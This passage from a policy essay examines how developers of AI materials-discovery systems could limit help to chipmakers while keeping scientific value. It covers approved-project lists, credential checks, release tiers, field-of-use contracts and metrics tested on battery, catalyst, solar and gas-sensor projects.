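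The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* contains 26 entries. The one on microelectronics mentions "ultra-efficient semiconductors for AI computing", so the programme aims to produce results that a chip boundary would withhold. A developer could copy the list and remove microelectronics and data centres, but a search for a gate insulator would still fit under "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality". An entry has to name a product, such as a solid electrolyte for car batteries, to exclude that search.

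### Unexpected discoveries

Narrow projects make chance discoveries less likely. If Bell Labs had had an approved-project rule, the lamp test that led to its silicon solar cell would have been outside Pearson's project, and he might not have been free to tell Chapin about it.

A developer could delete every result outside the approved project. That would be safe but wasteful, since useful materials often turn up in unrelated research, as Chen and colleagues found with crystals for capturing carbon dioxide. If the developer instead handed over everything the system found, a solar project could deliver a new metal for chip wiring, and a user could choose a project for such by-products.

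A better option is to hold unexpected results until someone reviews them. The reviewer could pass a result to another approved project, open a new project for it or withhold it. The reviewer would have to apply the added-contribution test, but to far fewer results than an output filter would send to a person. The review also has to be quick. Doing it once a year, which is how often officials update the Genesis list, would be too slow.

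Someone also has to notice the discovery. An agent looking for solar absorbers will normally reject a metal without reporting it, however well it conducts. The developer would have to tell the agent to record rejected materials with outstanding properties, and that record would be valuable to a chipmaker if it leaked.

### Matching credentials to outputs

Wybitul proposes a more flexible way to limit users. The provider and outside experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credential each one requires. When the model produces an answer, a classifier identifies its category and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user doesn't, the system refuses and names the missing credential, though it may answer and log the exchange for review if the classifier's confidence is low.

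In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. The system refuses ambiguous requests by default, because people can split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. An attacker would then need real credentials, not just clever wording.

The proposal's best feature is that it can make a restriction less harmful to legitimate users. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, users lose nothing and some gain access. Checking everyone who asks about pathogens would go further, but Wybitul estimates from a million conversations with Claude that it would affect only 0.85% of requests. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. However, Wybitul did not test the proposed design.

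In a materials AI, sensitive requests would make up much more than 0.85% of the total, because chips depend on nearly every property that other technologies do. The extra checks might still be acceptable, because the users would mostly be laboratories and companies that sign contracts anyway, and the few dollars the checks cost is little compared with the cost of an experiment.

A suitable credential is much harder to find. A biosafety certification is evidence that its holder can handle pathogens responsibly, but an engineer at a chipmaker could pass any test of competence and honesty and still be someone the developer wants to exclude. The credential would have to show what the engineer's employer makes, and even that may not be enough to decide whom to exclude. Samsung companies, for example, make both chips and batteries.

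Wybitul's system is also designed to stop people who would misuse an answer, but an answer can help improve chips without being misused. Suppose a verified battery researcher receives the recipe for a nitride that keeps copper from spreading, uses it as promised and publishes the result. A chipmaker can then read the paper and try the nitride around its wiring, even though every credential check worked.

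Limiting users does more to prevent direct help with chip engineering. Periodic Labs, an American start-up that trains AI on experiments from its own laboratory, was helping a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips didn't dissipate heat well by training custom agents for its engineers, according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). A chipmaker can't get that service from published papers, because an agent has to work with the factory's own measurements. These agents could also reduce the number of passes through the factory. The chipmaker could still hire another AI company, so the effect depends on how many providers adopt the same limit.

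### What to release

Even with an approved project and user, the developer has to decide how much to hand over. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* describes two versions of the service already sold by Lila Sciences, an American company that builds AI-controlled laboratories. In the first, Lila runs the search and delivers materials, protocols and data. In the second, the customer's researchers use the system themselves. The first is easier to restrict, because Lila chooses what to deliver.

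In the table, each form of release includes the ones above it.

| Release | What a solar or battery researcher still lacks | What a chipmaker can take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished material or device | Any instructions for making or improving it | Its composition and layers, from analysing a sample |
| Its measured properties | The same, though the researcher can design a cell around the material | Proof that a material can perform this well |
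| The explanation and recipe | The failed attempts, which show what to avoid | A principle to try on other materials, and a starting point for making this one |
| The full dataset | Predictions for materials that nobody has tested | Rejected materials that might suit a chip |
| The model itself | Almost nothing | Predictions for any material it chooses |

Selling only a finished product offers limited protection, because the product itself may help chipmakers. X-ray diffraction can identify the crystals in a sample from the pattern of X-rays they scatter. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview with Periodic's co-founder Liam Fedus, reports that the company's first model interprets these patterns and outscored GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark. Solar researchers could use such a model to check their films, but a chipmaker could also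 use it to identify the crystals in a competitor's films.

Measured properties give a chipmaker a reason to start looking. If a successful search is worth v, costs c and succeeds with probability p, it pays when

p · v > c

A search with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if the material is worth more than 20 times the cost of the search. Suppose the chipmaker then sees a data sheet that gives the resistivity of the invented sensor film, but not what the film is made of, and raises its estimate to 50%. The material now has to be worth just over twice the cost.

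An explanation can be useful for materials the project never studied. One of Lila's three government-funded projects, described in Lila Sciences' *Powering American Science* (2026), will study more than 1,000 samples of wide-gap semiconductors, such as zinc oxide and aluminium nitride, to find new equations for how current leaks through them and how they break down at high voltage. Lila expects the results to improve power electronics, including those in AI data centres. These mostly fall outside a sensible chip boundary, so a reviewer might approve the project. But gate insulators also leak and break down, and an equation general enough to cover them would help chipmakers. The other two projects turn waste carbon into chemicals and plastic, and would be much easier to approve.

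Knowing how to make a material is often more useful than knowing its name. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested whether general language models could find insulators that conduct heat well enough for chipmakers to stack memory on top of processors. All seven models found new candidates that were stable according to calculations. Of more than 500 candidates, only one came with a recipe that a grader considered plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). Stronger models have come out since, and they may write better recipes. For now, withholding a candidate's recipe would leave a chipmaker with considerable work to do, but a battery company would have to do the same work.

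According to 机器之心, Fedus complains that papers leave out important details of how a material was made and almost never report failures. He also says old simulation data are nearly useless to someone who doesn't know what the researchers were trying to do. A full dataset, recording the hypothesis, procedure and outcome of every experiment, would be valuable to battery researchers because it would fill those gaps. Chipmakers could also use it to find ion-blocking materials that a battery project rejects.

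A reasonable compromise would be to give approved users the finished material, its properties, the explanation and the recipe, but only for the product named in the project. The developer would keep the rejected materials and let users query the model without downloading it. Similarly, the Finnish chemicals company Kemira received only 20 validated candidates from CuspAI, out of 300 trillion possible structures. The drawback is that other scientists would repeat failures the developer already knows about.

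### Companies that serve both markets

Few AI materials companies have a commercial reason to accept such limits. North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries* lists the 31 industrial partners in a network built around CuspAI's platform. At least ten design chips, manufacture them or build chipmaking equipment, including AMD, Samsung, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Two, Oxford PV and Caelux, specialise in solar technology. Nvidia supplies the computing infrastructure.

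Chip companies also help finance this work. CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution* lists Samsung and Nvidia's venture capital arm among the investors who have put in more than $650 million. The same Nvidia fund has invested in Periodic and Lila, whose backers also include the chipmaker Analog Devices, according to Lila Sciences' *Announcing the close of our Series A*. When Lila was preparing to open its platform to customers, it reported interest from energy, semiconductor and drug companies, according to The Star's *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). A company that turned chipmakers away would lose customers and might find it harder to raise money, so a limit is more realistic where a government or charity pays for the research.

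A company that serves both markets can also transfer knowledge between customers who never see each other's data. CuspAI keeps each partner's data in a private part of its platform, but it also promises in its announcement that every validated experimental result from the network's programmes will add to its training dataset. If a solar project's results enter that dataset, they could improve the predictions a chipmaker receives.

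Published research can reach chipmakers in the same way. CuspAI has exclusive rights to train AI on two large collections of crystal structures, the Cambridge Structural Database and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. It also licenses scientific papers from Wiley. A solar laboratory that publishes a new crystal structure may therefore contribute to a system that chipmakers use, even if no chipmaker reads the paper.

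### Writing the limit into a contract

Patent licences often include a field-of-use clause, which lets the licensee use an invention for some products and not others. A contract for an AI materials project could do the same:

> The customer may use the results only to develop, make and sell solar cells. It may not use them, or let anyone else use them, to develop or make logic chips, memory chips or the equipment for producing them. The developer will not use the results to train any model that serves chipmakers.

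The last sentence matters because a restriction on the customer alone would leave the developer free to use the knowledge in chip work. The contract should also state who reviews unexpected results and how quickly, and give an auditor access to the project's logs. Without an audit, a company with both solar and chip divisions could pass results between them without outsiders knowing.

Publication is harder to handle. The contract could give the developer 60 days to comment on a manuscript, the period the Corson panel suggested, but once the paper is out, the contract does not bind its readers. A ban on publishing would keep the finding from other solar researchers, and an American university that accepted such a ban could lose its exemption from export controls.

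A patent could provide partial protection against use in chips. The developer could publish the recipe, license it freely for solar cells and refuse to license it for chips. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, and hafnium oxide took eleven years to get from published calculations to processors, so a patent could still be in force when a material was ready for chips. But the patent would apply only in countries that had granted it, and the owner might struggle to prove what a chipmaker was doing inside its factory. A chipmaker could also use the published explanation to look for a similar material that the patent doesn't cover.

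## Testing the boundary on four research projects

A restriction is worth having if it allows most of the science and blocks most of the help to chipmakers. A developer can measure both and compare restrictions by testing them on the same projects. The four test cases here are a solid battery electrolyte, a catalyst for making hydrogen, a solar cell that stacks a perovskite on silicon, and a gas sensor built on a transistor with a channel three atoms thick.

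### The two measurements

The first measurement is the scientific value kept. Researchers do the same task with the unrestricted system, with the restricted one and with neither, and each attempt gets a score S. The share of the value that survives is

K = (S_restricted − S_neither) / (S_unrestricted − S_neither)

K is 100% if the restriction costs the researchers nothing, and zero if they might as well have no system at all.

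Benchmarks are the easiest source of scores. *OBELiX* (2025) collects measured conductivities of lithium electrolytes, and *Li-P-S Electrolyte Materials as a Benchmark for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) offers a test for atomistic models. *How accurate are foundational machine learning interatomic potentials for heterogeneous catalysis?* (2025) does the same for catalysts. But a system can do well on a benchmark without finding good materials. Most catalyst screening, for example, relies on how strongly molecules bind to a surface, and *Adsorption energies are necessary but not sufficient to identify good catalysts* (2025) argues that this measure is not enough on its own.

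Published measurements are also a poor basis for comparison. *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* points out that laboratories test catalysts at different acidities and temperatures and with different amounts of material, so their results may not be comparable. Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe the same problem with electrolytes, whose measured conductivity depends on details such as the density of the sample. A developer should therefore have one laboratory make and measure the materials that both versions of the system propose.

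Such a trial can detect only large losses, so benchmarks are better for finding small ones. In the electrolyte project below, a robotic laboratory found 18 promising compositions in 78 trials, or 23%. Suppose a restricted system found 15. The developer would need about 1,800 trials with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, even if every trial were independent.

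The second measurement is the chip contribution that still gets through. The developer gives three groups of chip engineers the same task, such as finding a metal for very narrow wires. All of them can use published papers and the AI tools they already have. One group also receives whatever the restricted system releases, and another receives everything from the unrestricted system. If t is the time a group takes, the share that gets through is

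L = (t_neither − t_restricted) / (t_neither − t_unrestricted)

If the groups take 40 weeks without either system, 38 with the restricted one and 30 with the unrestricted one, L is 2/10, or 20%. The task could also be a manufacturing step, such as atomic layer deposition, which *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) uses as its test case.

Asking a panel of chip engineers how many weeks each released result would save them would be cheaper. The developer should mix in results from published papers, so that the panel can't tell which ones came from the system. A panel will sometimes be badly wrong, as people in the industry were about atomic layer deposition. The developer should also report the number of weeks alongside any percentage, because even 100% of half a week hardly matters.

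K and L need to be read together, because a restriction separates science from chips only to the extent that K is higher than L. If both are 70%, the developer could have achieved roughly the same result by running the unrestricted system 70% as much.

Each of the four projects faces the same restrictions:

- **Training data.** The developer leaves out every arrangement of atoms that contains silicon, germanium, gallium, arsenic or hafnium.
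- **Output filter.** A language model applies the added-contribution test to each result.
- **Line at chip engineering.** The system may not design transistors or memory cells, or develop the steps for making them.
- **Approved projects.** The customer receives the material and its recipe for one named product, while the developer keeps the rejected materials and the model.

### A solid battery electrolyte

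A solid electrolyte lets ions pass between a battery's electrodes but blocks electrons. Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, searched for sodium electrolytes in the NASICON family, whose crystals contain phosphate or silicate groups and leave room for sodium to move. A program proposed each composition, and an autonomous laboratory called the A-Lab made it and checked the resulting crystals with X-rays. When an unwanted compound appeared, the program reduced the amounts of the elements responsible. Its first mixture of hafnium, zirconium and germanium was only about 53% NASICON by weight, but the next, with much less germanium, was pure.

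Two of the 18 promising compositions conducted ions especially well. Their conductivities were 3.96 and 3.17 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) inside the crystal grains but only 0.7 and 0.3 mS/cm across the whole sample, because ions cross the boundaries between grains slowly.

A project can also improve the recipe for a known electrolyte. Balzat, Calaminus and colleagues (*Optimize Before You Synthesize*, 2026) used an algorithm to choose the heating temperature and time for Li₇SiPS₈. In 32 experiments, they raised its conductivity from 2 to more than 7 mS/cm and cut the heating time from 100 hours to 24. They then examined six samples with several techniques and found no clear structural reason for the improvement. This result would be of little use to a chipmaker because it is a recipe for one battery powder, with no general explanation of why it works.

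Chip researchers use battery materials, mainly in an experimental type of memory. *Low-Power Ionically Tunable Bilayer MoS2 Synaptic Transistors* (Levit, Ber and colleagues, 2025) reports a transistor with a layer of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery cathode material, under its channel. A voltage pulse on the gate pushes lithium ions into the channel, which then conducts better until another pulse pulls them out. The transistor can be set to tens of conductance values, so it could be used to store the weights of a neural network. *In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* describes an array of similar devices that use LiPON, an electrolyte from thin-film batteries.

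These devices need an electrolyte with much the same properties as a battery's. *Emerging Electrolyte-Gated Transistors* lists ionic conductivities of 1 to 10 mS/cm, stability at more than 3 volts and very low electron leakage among the advantages of solid electrolytes for controlling transistors. A better battery electrolyte could therefore also be a better memory material.

For now the contribution is small. Levit and colleagues used pulses one second long, and they estimate that their device could not go much below 25 microseconds without smaller dimensions and better contacts. *Battery‐Inspired Electrochemical Synapses for Neuromorphic Applications* says solid electrolytes are highly compatible with semiconductor manufacturing, but Levit and colleagues warn that the solid electrolyte LiPON may not be fully compatible and may degrade over time. Sodium is worse, because it drifts through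 gate insulators and shifts the threshold voltage, so chip factories work hard to keep it out.

The training-data restriction would do a lot of damage here for almost no benefit. Li₇SiPS₈ and every NASICON with silicate groups contain silicon, and Rendy and colleagues' test mixtures also contained hafnium and germanium. The output filter would pass nearly every report that didn't mention memory. Drawing the line at chip engineering would withhold nothing, and the approved-project list would withhold only the rejected materials.

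### A catalyst for making hydrogen

Splitting water with electricity produces hydrogen at one electrode and oxygen at the other. In *Work Function and High-Coverage Adsorption Energy*, Liasi, Zerdoumi and colleagues (2026) studied the hydrogen side. They deposited silver, gold, palladium and platinum on three wafers, varying the mixture across each one, and measured catalytic activity at 342 spots per wafer. They then used neural networks trained on DFT calculations to estimate how strongly each mixture binds hydrogen and its work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of the surface.

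A formula that used only the work function matched the measured activity with an average R² of 0.903. One that used only hydrogen binding, corrected for how crowded the surface is, reached 0.955, and one that used both properties reached 0.969. The researchers fitted the formulas to each wafer separately, so these values show how well the properties explain the existing measurements, not how well they would predict a new alloy's activity.

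The work function matters for transistors too. If a chipmaker replaces the gate metal with one whose work function is higher by ΔΦ, the threshold voltage ideally changes by

ΔV_threshold = ΔΦ / e

where e is the charge of an electron. The network's average error of 0.018 eV would correspond to only 0.018 volts. But the network predicts the work function of a clean metal surface in a vacuum, and contact with hafnium oxide can shift the value by several tenths of an eV. Chipmakers also avoid gold and silver near transistors, because both create harmful defects in silicon. The list of good catalysts would therefore be of little use to them. The trained network would be more useful, since someone could train it further on the metals and nitrides that chipmakers do use.

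The project's atomistic model is more closely connected to chips. Liasi and colleagues used a version of UMA, Meta's universal atomistic model, to find the starting positions of the atoms. *Fine-Tuning a Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential for Oxygen Plasma Interactions with WS2* (Kwon, Rosen and Graves, 2026) used an earlier version to simulate oxygen ions hitting tungsten disulfide, a candidate for very thin transistor channels. Chipmakers could use that reaction to remove the material one layer at a time.

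UMA has separate settings for different kinds of chemistry, and the setting for catalysts was a better starting point for fine-tuning than the one for general inorganic materials. Even without fine-tuning, the catalyst setting reproduced the amounts of sulfur and oxygen bound at the surface. Neither setting's training data included ion impacts like these. But the ions carried only 15 eV, far less energy than the fragments that SevenNet-0 failed to simulate.

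The training-data restriction would not affect Liasi and colleagues' project, because their alloys contain none of the five deleted elements. It would also keep the tungsten, sulfur and oxygen data that Kwon and colleagues needed. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026), a paper on the oxygen side, describes sputtering thin films onto silicon and platinum-coated silicon. An output filter might mistake this for chipmaking, although the silicon only supports the catalyst. Drawing the line at chip engineering would allow all the catalyst work and stop the system from developing the etching step, but anyone with a copy of the model could still use it to develop that step. Of the four restrictions, only the approved-project list separates the alloy from the model.

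### A perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell

In a tandem cell, the perovskite on top absorbs the more energetic light and the silicon underneath absorbs much of the rest. Recent AI work has concentrated on the perovskite. *From Literature to Lab* (2026) describes a language model specialised in perovskites that helped an optimisation program search for recipes on a solar-cell simulator. The best cell made from an AI-designed recipe converted more than 26.0% of the energy in sunlight, but it was a perovskite cell, not a tandem. A tandem's top layer usually needs a wider band gap, so the recipe would have to change.

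Other projects look for additives that repair defects in the perovskite. According to *Quantum optoelectronics in semiconductor solar cell materials and devices* (2026), researchers used machine learning to screen more than 250,000 organic molecules, and some of the resulting cells exceeded 25% efficiency. These findings are among the easiest to release because the additives suit perovskite chemistry and most would break down at the temperatures of chip manufacturing, as would the perovskites in most high-efficiency cells.

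Another solar project in the same review is harder to separate from chip research. It used neural networks to predict band gaps and band alignments for thousands of pairs of a perovskite and a two-dimensional semiconductor. Band alignment describes how the energy bands of two materials line up where they meet, which determines whether electrons can cross easily. The perovskites have little to do with chips, but the two-dimensional semiconductors include molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂). Transistor designers also need to know where the bands of MoS₂ lie to choose a contact metal or a gate insulator.

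The silicon half of the tandem shares the most with chips, as silicon solar cells did in Fuller's time. Manufacturers can also make the thin films between the layers by atomic layer deposition, which chipmakers also use. But chipmakers already know far more about silicon than they are likely to learn from a solar project, so little of this would pass the added-contribution test.

The training-data restriction would keep the work on perovskites but remove the work on silicon and on the interface between the two. An output filter would probably withhold the alignments of two-dimensional semiconductors and some results on film deposition. A rule that restricted only chip engineering would withhold nothing. With an approved-project list, the developer could release the cell's recipe and hold the alignment data for review.

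### A gas sensor on a two-dimensional transistor

A transistor with a channel of MoS₂ can detect gases because almost every atom in the channel is at or next to the surface. Nitrogen dioxide sticks to the surface and takes electrons from the channel, while ammonia donates them. Both gases also scatter electrons in the channel, which lowers electron mobility.

The example here is a physics simulation, not a neural network, and stands in for work that an AI agent could do. *Multiscale ensemble Monte Carlo of transport and gas sensing in monolayer MoS2* (2026) follows simulated electrons as they move and scatter. One curve relating conductivity to gas coverage reproduced the response of one published sensor to both gases, and of another to nitrogen dioxide. Only the constant for how strongly the gas binds had to differ. In the simplest description, the Langmuir model, the share of binding sites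 that gas molecules occupy is

θ = b·p / (1 + b·p)

where p is the gas pressure and b is the binding constant. *A Langmuir-Like Adsorption Model for MoS2 Gas Sensors* (2026) develops a variant of it. The values of b for nitrogen dioxide in the two sensors differed by a factor of about a hundred, which corresponds to binding energies of 0.47 and 0.60 eV.

The simulation also suggests that a sensor is more sensitive when its channel has fewer electrons, because the same donated charge then makes more difference. With 5% of the sites occupied by ammonia, the response was 59% in a channel with 10¹² electrons per square centimetre, but only 25% in one with three times as many. A processor instead needs channels with plenty of electrons and no response to molecules on the surface.

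The products do differ in that way, but a simulation of either one has to get the electrons' mobility and scattering right. Levit and colleagues used MoS₂ as the channel of their memory device, and they call it one of the most thoroughly studied two-dimensional semiconductors for future transistors. They say high contact resistance is one of the things that limit the device's speed. A sensor team would want to reduce that resistance too, so a solution would help both.

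The MoS₂ sensor project would help chips most, but the training-data restriction would miss it because MoS₂ contains none of the deleted elements. The output filter would block much of the work, including results needed for the sensor. Drawing the line at chip engineering would forbid the project outright, because the sensor is a transistor. An exception for sensors would let the system work on channels, contacts and gate insulators, which is most of what a chipmaker would ask for.

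A developer could approve a narrower project instead. The sensor company would use an existing MoS₂ transistor, and the AI system would work only on a coating that makes the transistor respond to one gas. Such a coating is of no use in a processor. The company would forgo any improvement in the transistor itself.

### Comparing the projects

None of these teams ran its project both with and without a restriction, so K and L are unknown. The table's entries for K and L are judgements based on what each project needs and what a chipmaker could do with the results.

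| | Basis | Battery electrolyte | Hydrogen catalyst | Tandem solar cell | Gas sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published result | Measured, except the sensor simulation | 18 promising compositions in 78 trials | Work function alone matches activity with R² of 0.903 | Over 26.0% efficiency, for a perovskite cell only | One simulated curve matches two real sensors |
| Link to chips | Published research | Battery materials in experimental memory | A catalyst model simulates a step towards etching | Silicon processing and film deposition | MoS₂ in experimental transistors and memory |
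| Withheld by the training-data restriction | Judgement | Many of the best candidates | Nothing | The silicon half | Nothing |
| Withheld by the output filter | Judgement | Almost nothing | A few results, some by mistake | Data on two-dimensional semiconductors | Most results about the transistor |
| Withheld by the line at chip engineering | Judgement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The whole project, unless sensors are exempt |
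| Withheld by the approved-project list | Judgement | Rejected materials | The trained models | Data on two-dimensional semiconductors | Everything except the coating |
| Value kept (K) with an approved-project list | Judgement | High | High | High | About half |
| Help to chipmakers with an approved-project list | Judgement | Very little | Very little | Little | Little, but substantial if the project includes the transistor |

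The approved-project list does best in all four cases, mainly because it can treat a material differently from the model or dataset behind it. It also depends most on the people who write and review the projects. The training-data restriction does worst because it harms the battery project, which is of little use to chipmakers, and doesn't affect the sensor project.

One of the two main reasons the projects differ is how much the property researchers want overlaps with what a transistor needs. Electrolyte researchers want mobile ions, which ruin an ordinary gate insulator. Catalyst researchers want the right surface reactions, and the work function matters to them only because it correlates with those reactions. Solar researchers want carriers that travel far before they are lost, which partly overlaps with what a transistor needs. For a transistor-based sensor, the overlap is almost complete.

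The other is whether the product is itself an electronic device. The battery researcher can finish the project without designing a contact or a gate. The solar researcher has to design contacts but not a gate, and the sensor researcher has to design both. A sensor that detected gas through a colour change would score much closer to the catalyst.

Cheng and colleagues argue that AI strategies for catalysis can't simply be reused for electrolytes, because catalysis depends mainly on surface reactions and electrolytes depend mainly on ions moving through the bulk. If methods transfer that poorly between two energy technologies, a chipmaker probably wouldn't gain much from an electrolyte campaign, which gives some support for separating research by material. But their argument doesn't extend to general atomistic models, since UMA moved from catalysts to plasma treatment with no extra training.

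### How a boundary ages

These judgements could change within a few years. If a chipmaker started producing processors with MoS₂ channels, the sensor project and the solar data on band alignment would immediately become more relevant to improving chips. Catalyst research would be affected too, because *Non‐Noble Metal Nanocatalysts for Hydrogen Evolution* describes using machine learning to predict which two-dimensional materials in the same family as MoS₂ make good hydrogen catalysts, including how doping affects them.

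Research on chip wiring could cause a similar change. The niobium phosphide films discussed earlier belong to a group of compounds called topological semimetals. *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects* (2025) compares niobium arsenide and several related compounds with the copper lines in current chips. Chemists also study one of these compounds, molybdenum phosphide, as a catalyst for producing hydrogen. A project on phosphide catalysts that seemed harmless in 2020 would now be worth reviewing again.

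A developer can watch for several signs that a boundary is out of date:

- Papers start to compare a material with a specific part of a current chip, as the niobium arsenide paper does with copper wiring.
- Chipmakers or their equipment suppliers fund the research, sign papers as co-authors or file patents on the material.
- Chemical suppliers begin to sell a gas for depositing it on wafers.
- Reviewers look again at a sample of old results and reverse more of the original decisions than before.

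The last sign matters because nobody can take back a released result. Suppose each result has a 2% chance per year of becoming compute-relevant as chipmakers adopt new materials. After ten years, about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of the results that were harmless on release would be compute-relevant. The actual rate is unknown, but the developer can estimate it by rechecking old releases. The developer should also act on the first sign without waiting for a chipmaker's announcement. Intel announced its hafnium-based transistors seven years after the first calculations, long after the useful science had become public.

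Entries should also be removed from the boundary list. Once chipmakers know how to use a material, withholding basic results about it does some harm to science and protects almost nothing. If entries are only ever added, the list will end up like the Pentagon's 700-page one.

The developer should repeat the benchmarks, which are inexpensive, with every new version of the AI system, since a better model or a new tool can change both K and L. The expert panel should meet once a year, and sooner if a chipmaker adopts a material that an approved project uses. The experiment with three groups of engineers could realistically be repeated every third year, because a single task might take most of a year. Each time, the engineers should use the best AI tools then on the market. If those tools already save them as many weeks as the unrestricted system would, the restriction no longer slows work on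 chips, and the developer can drop it.
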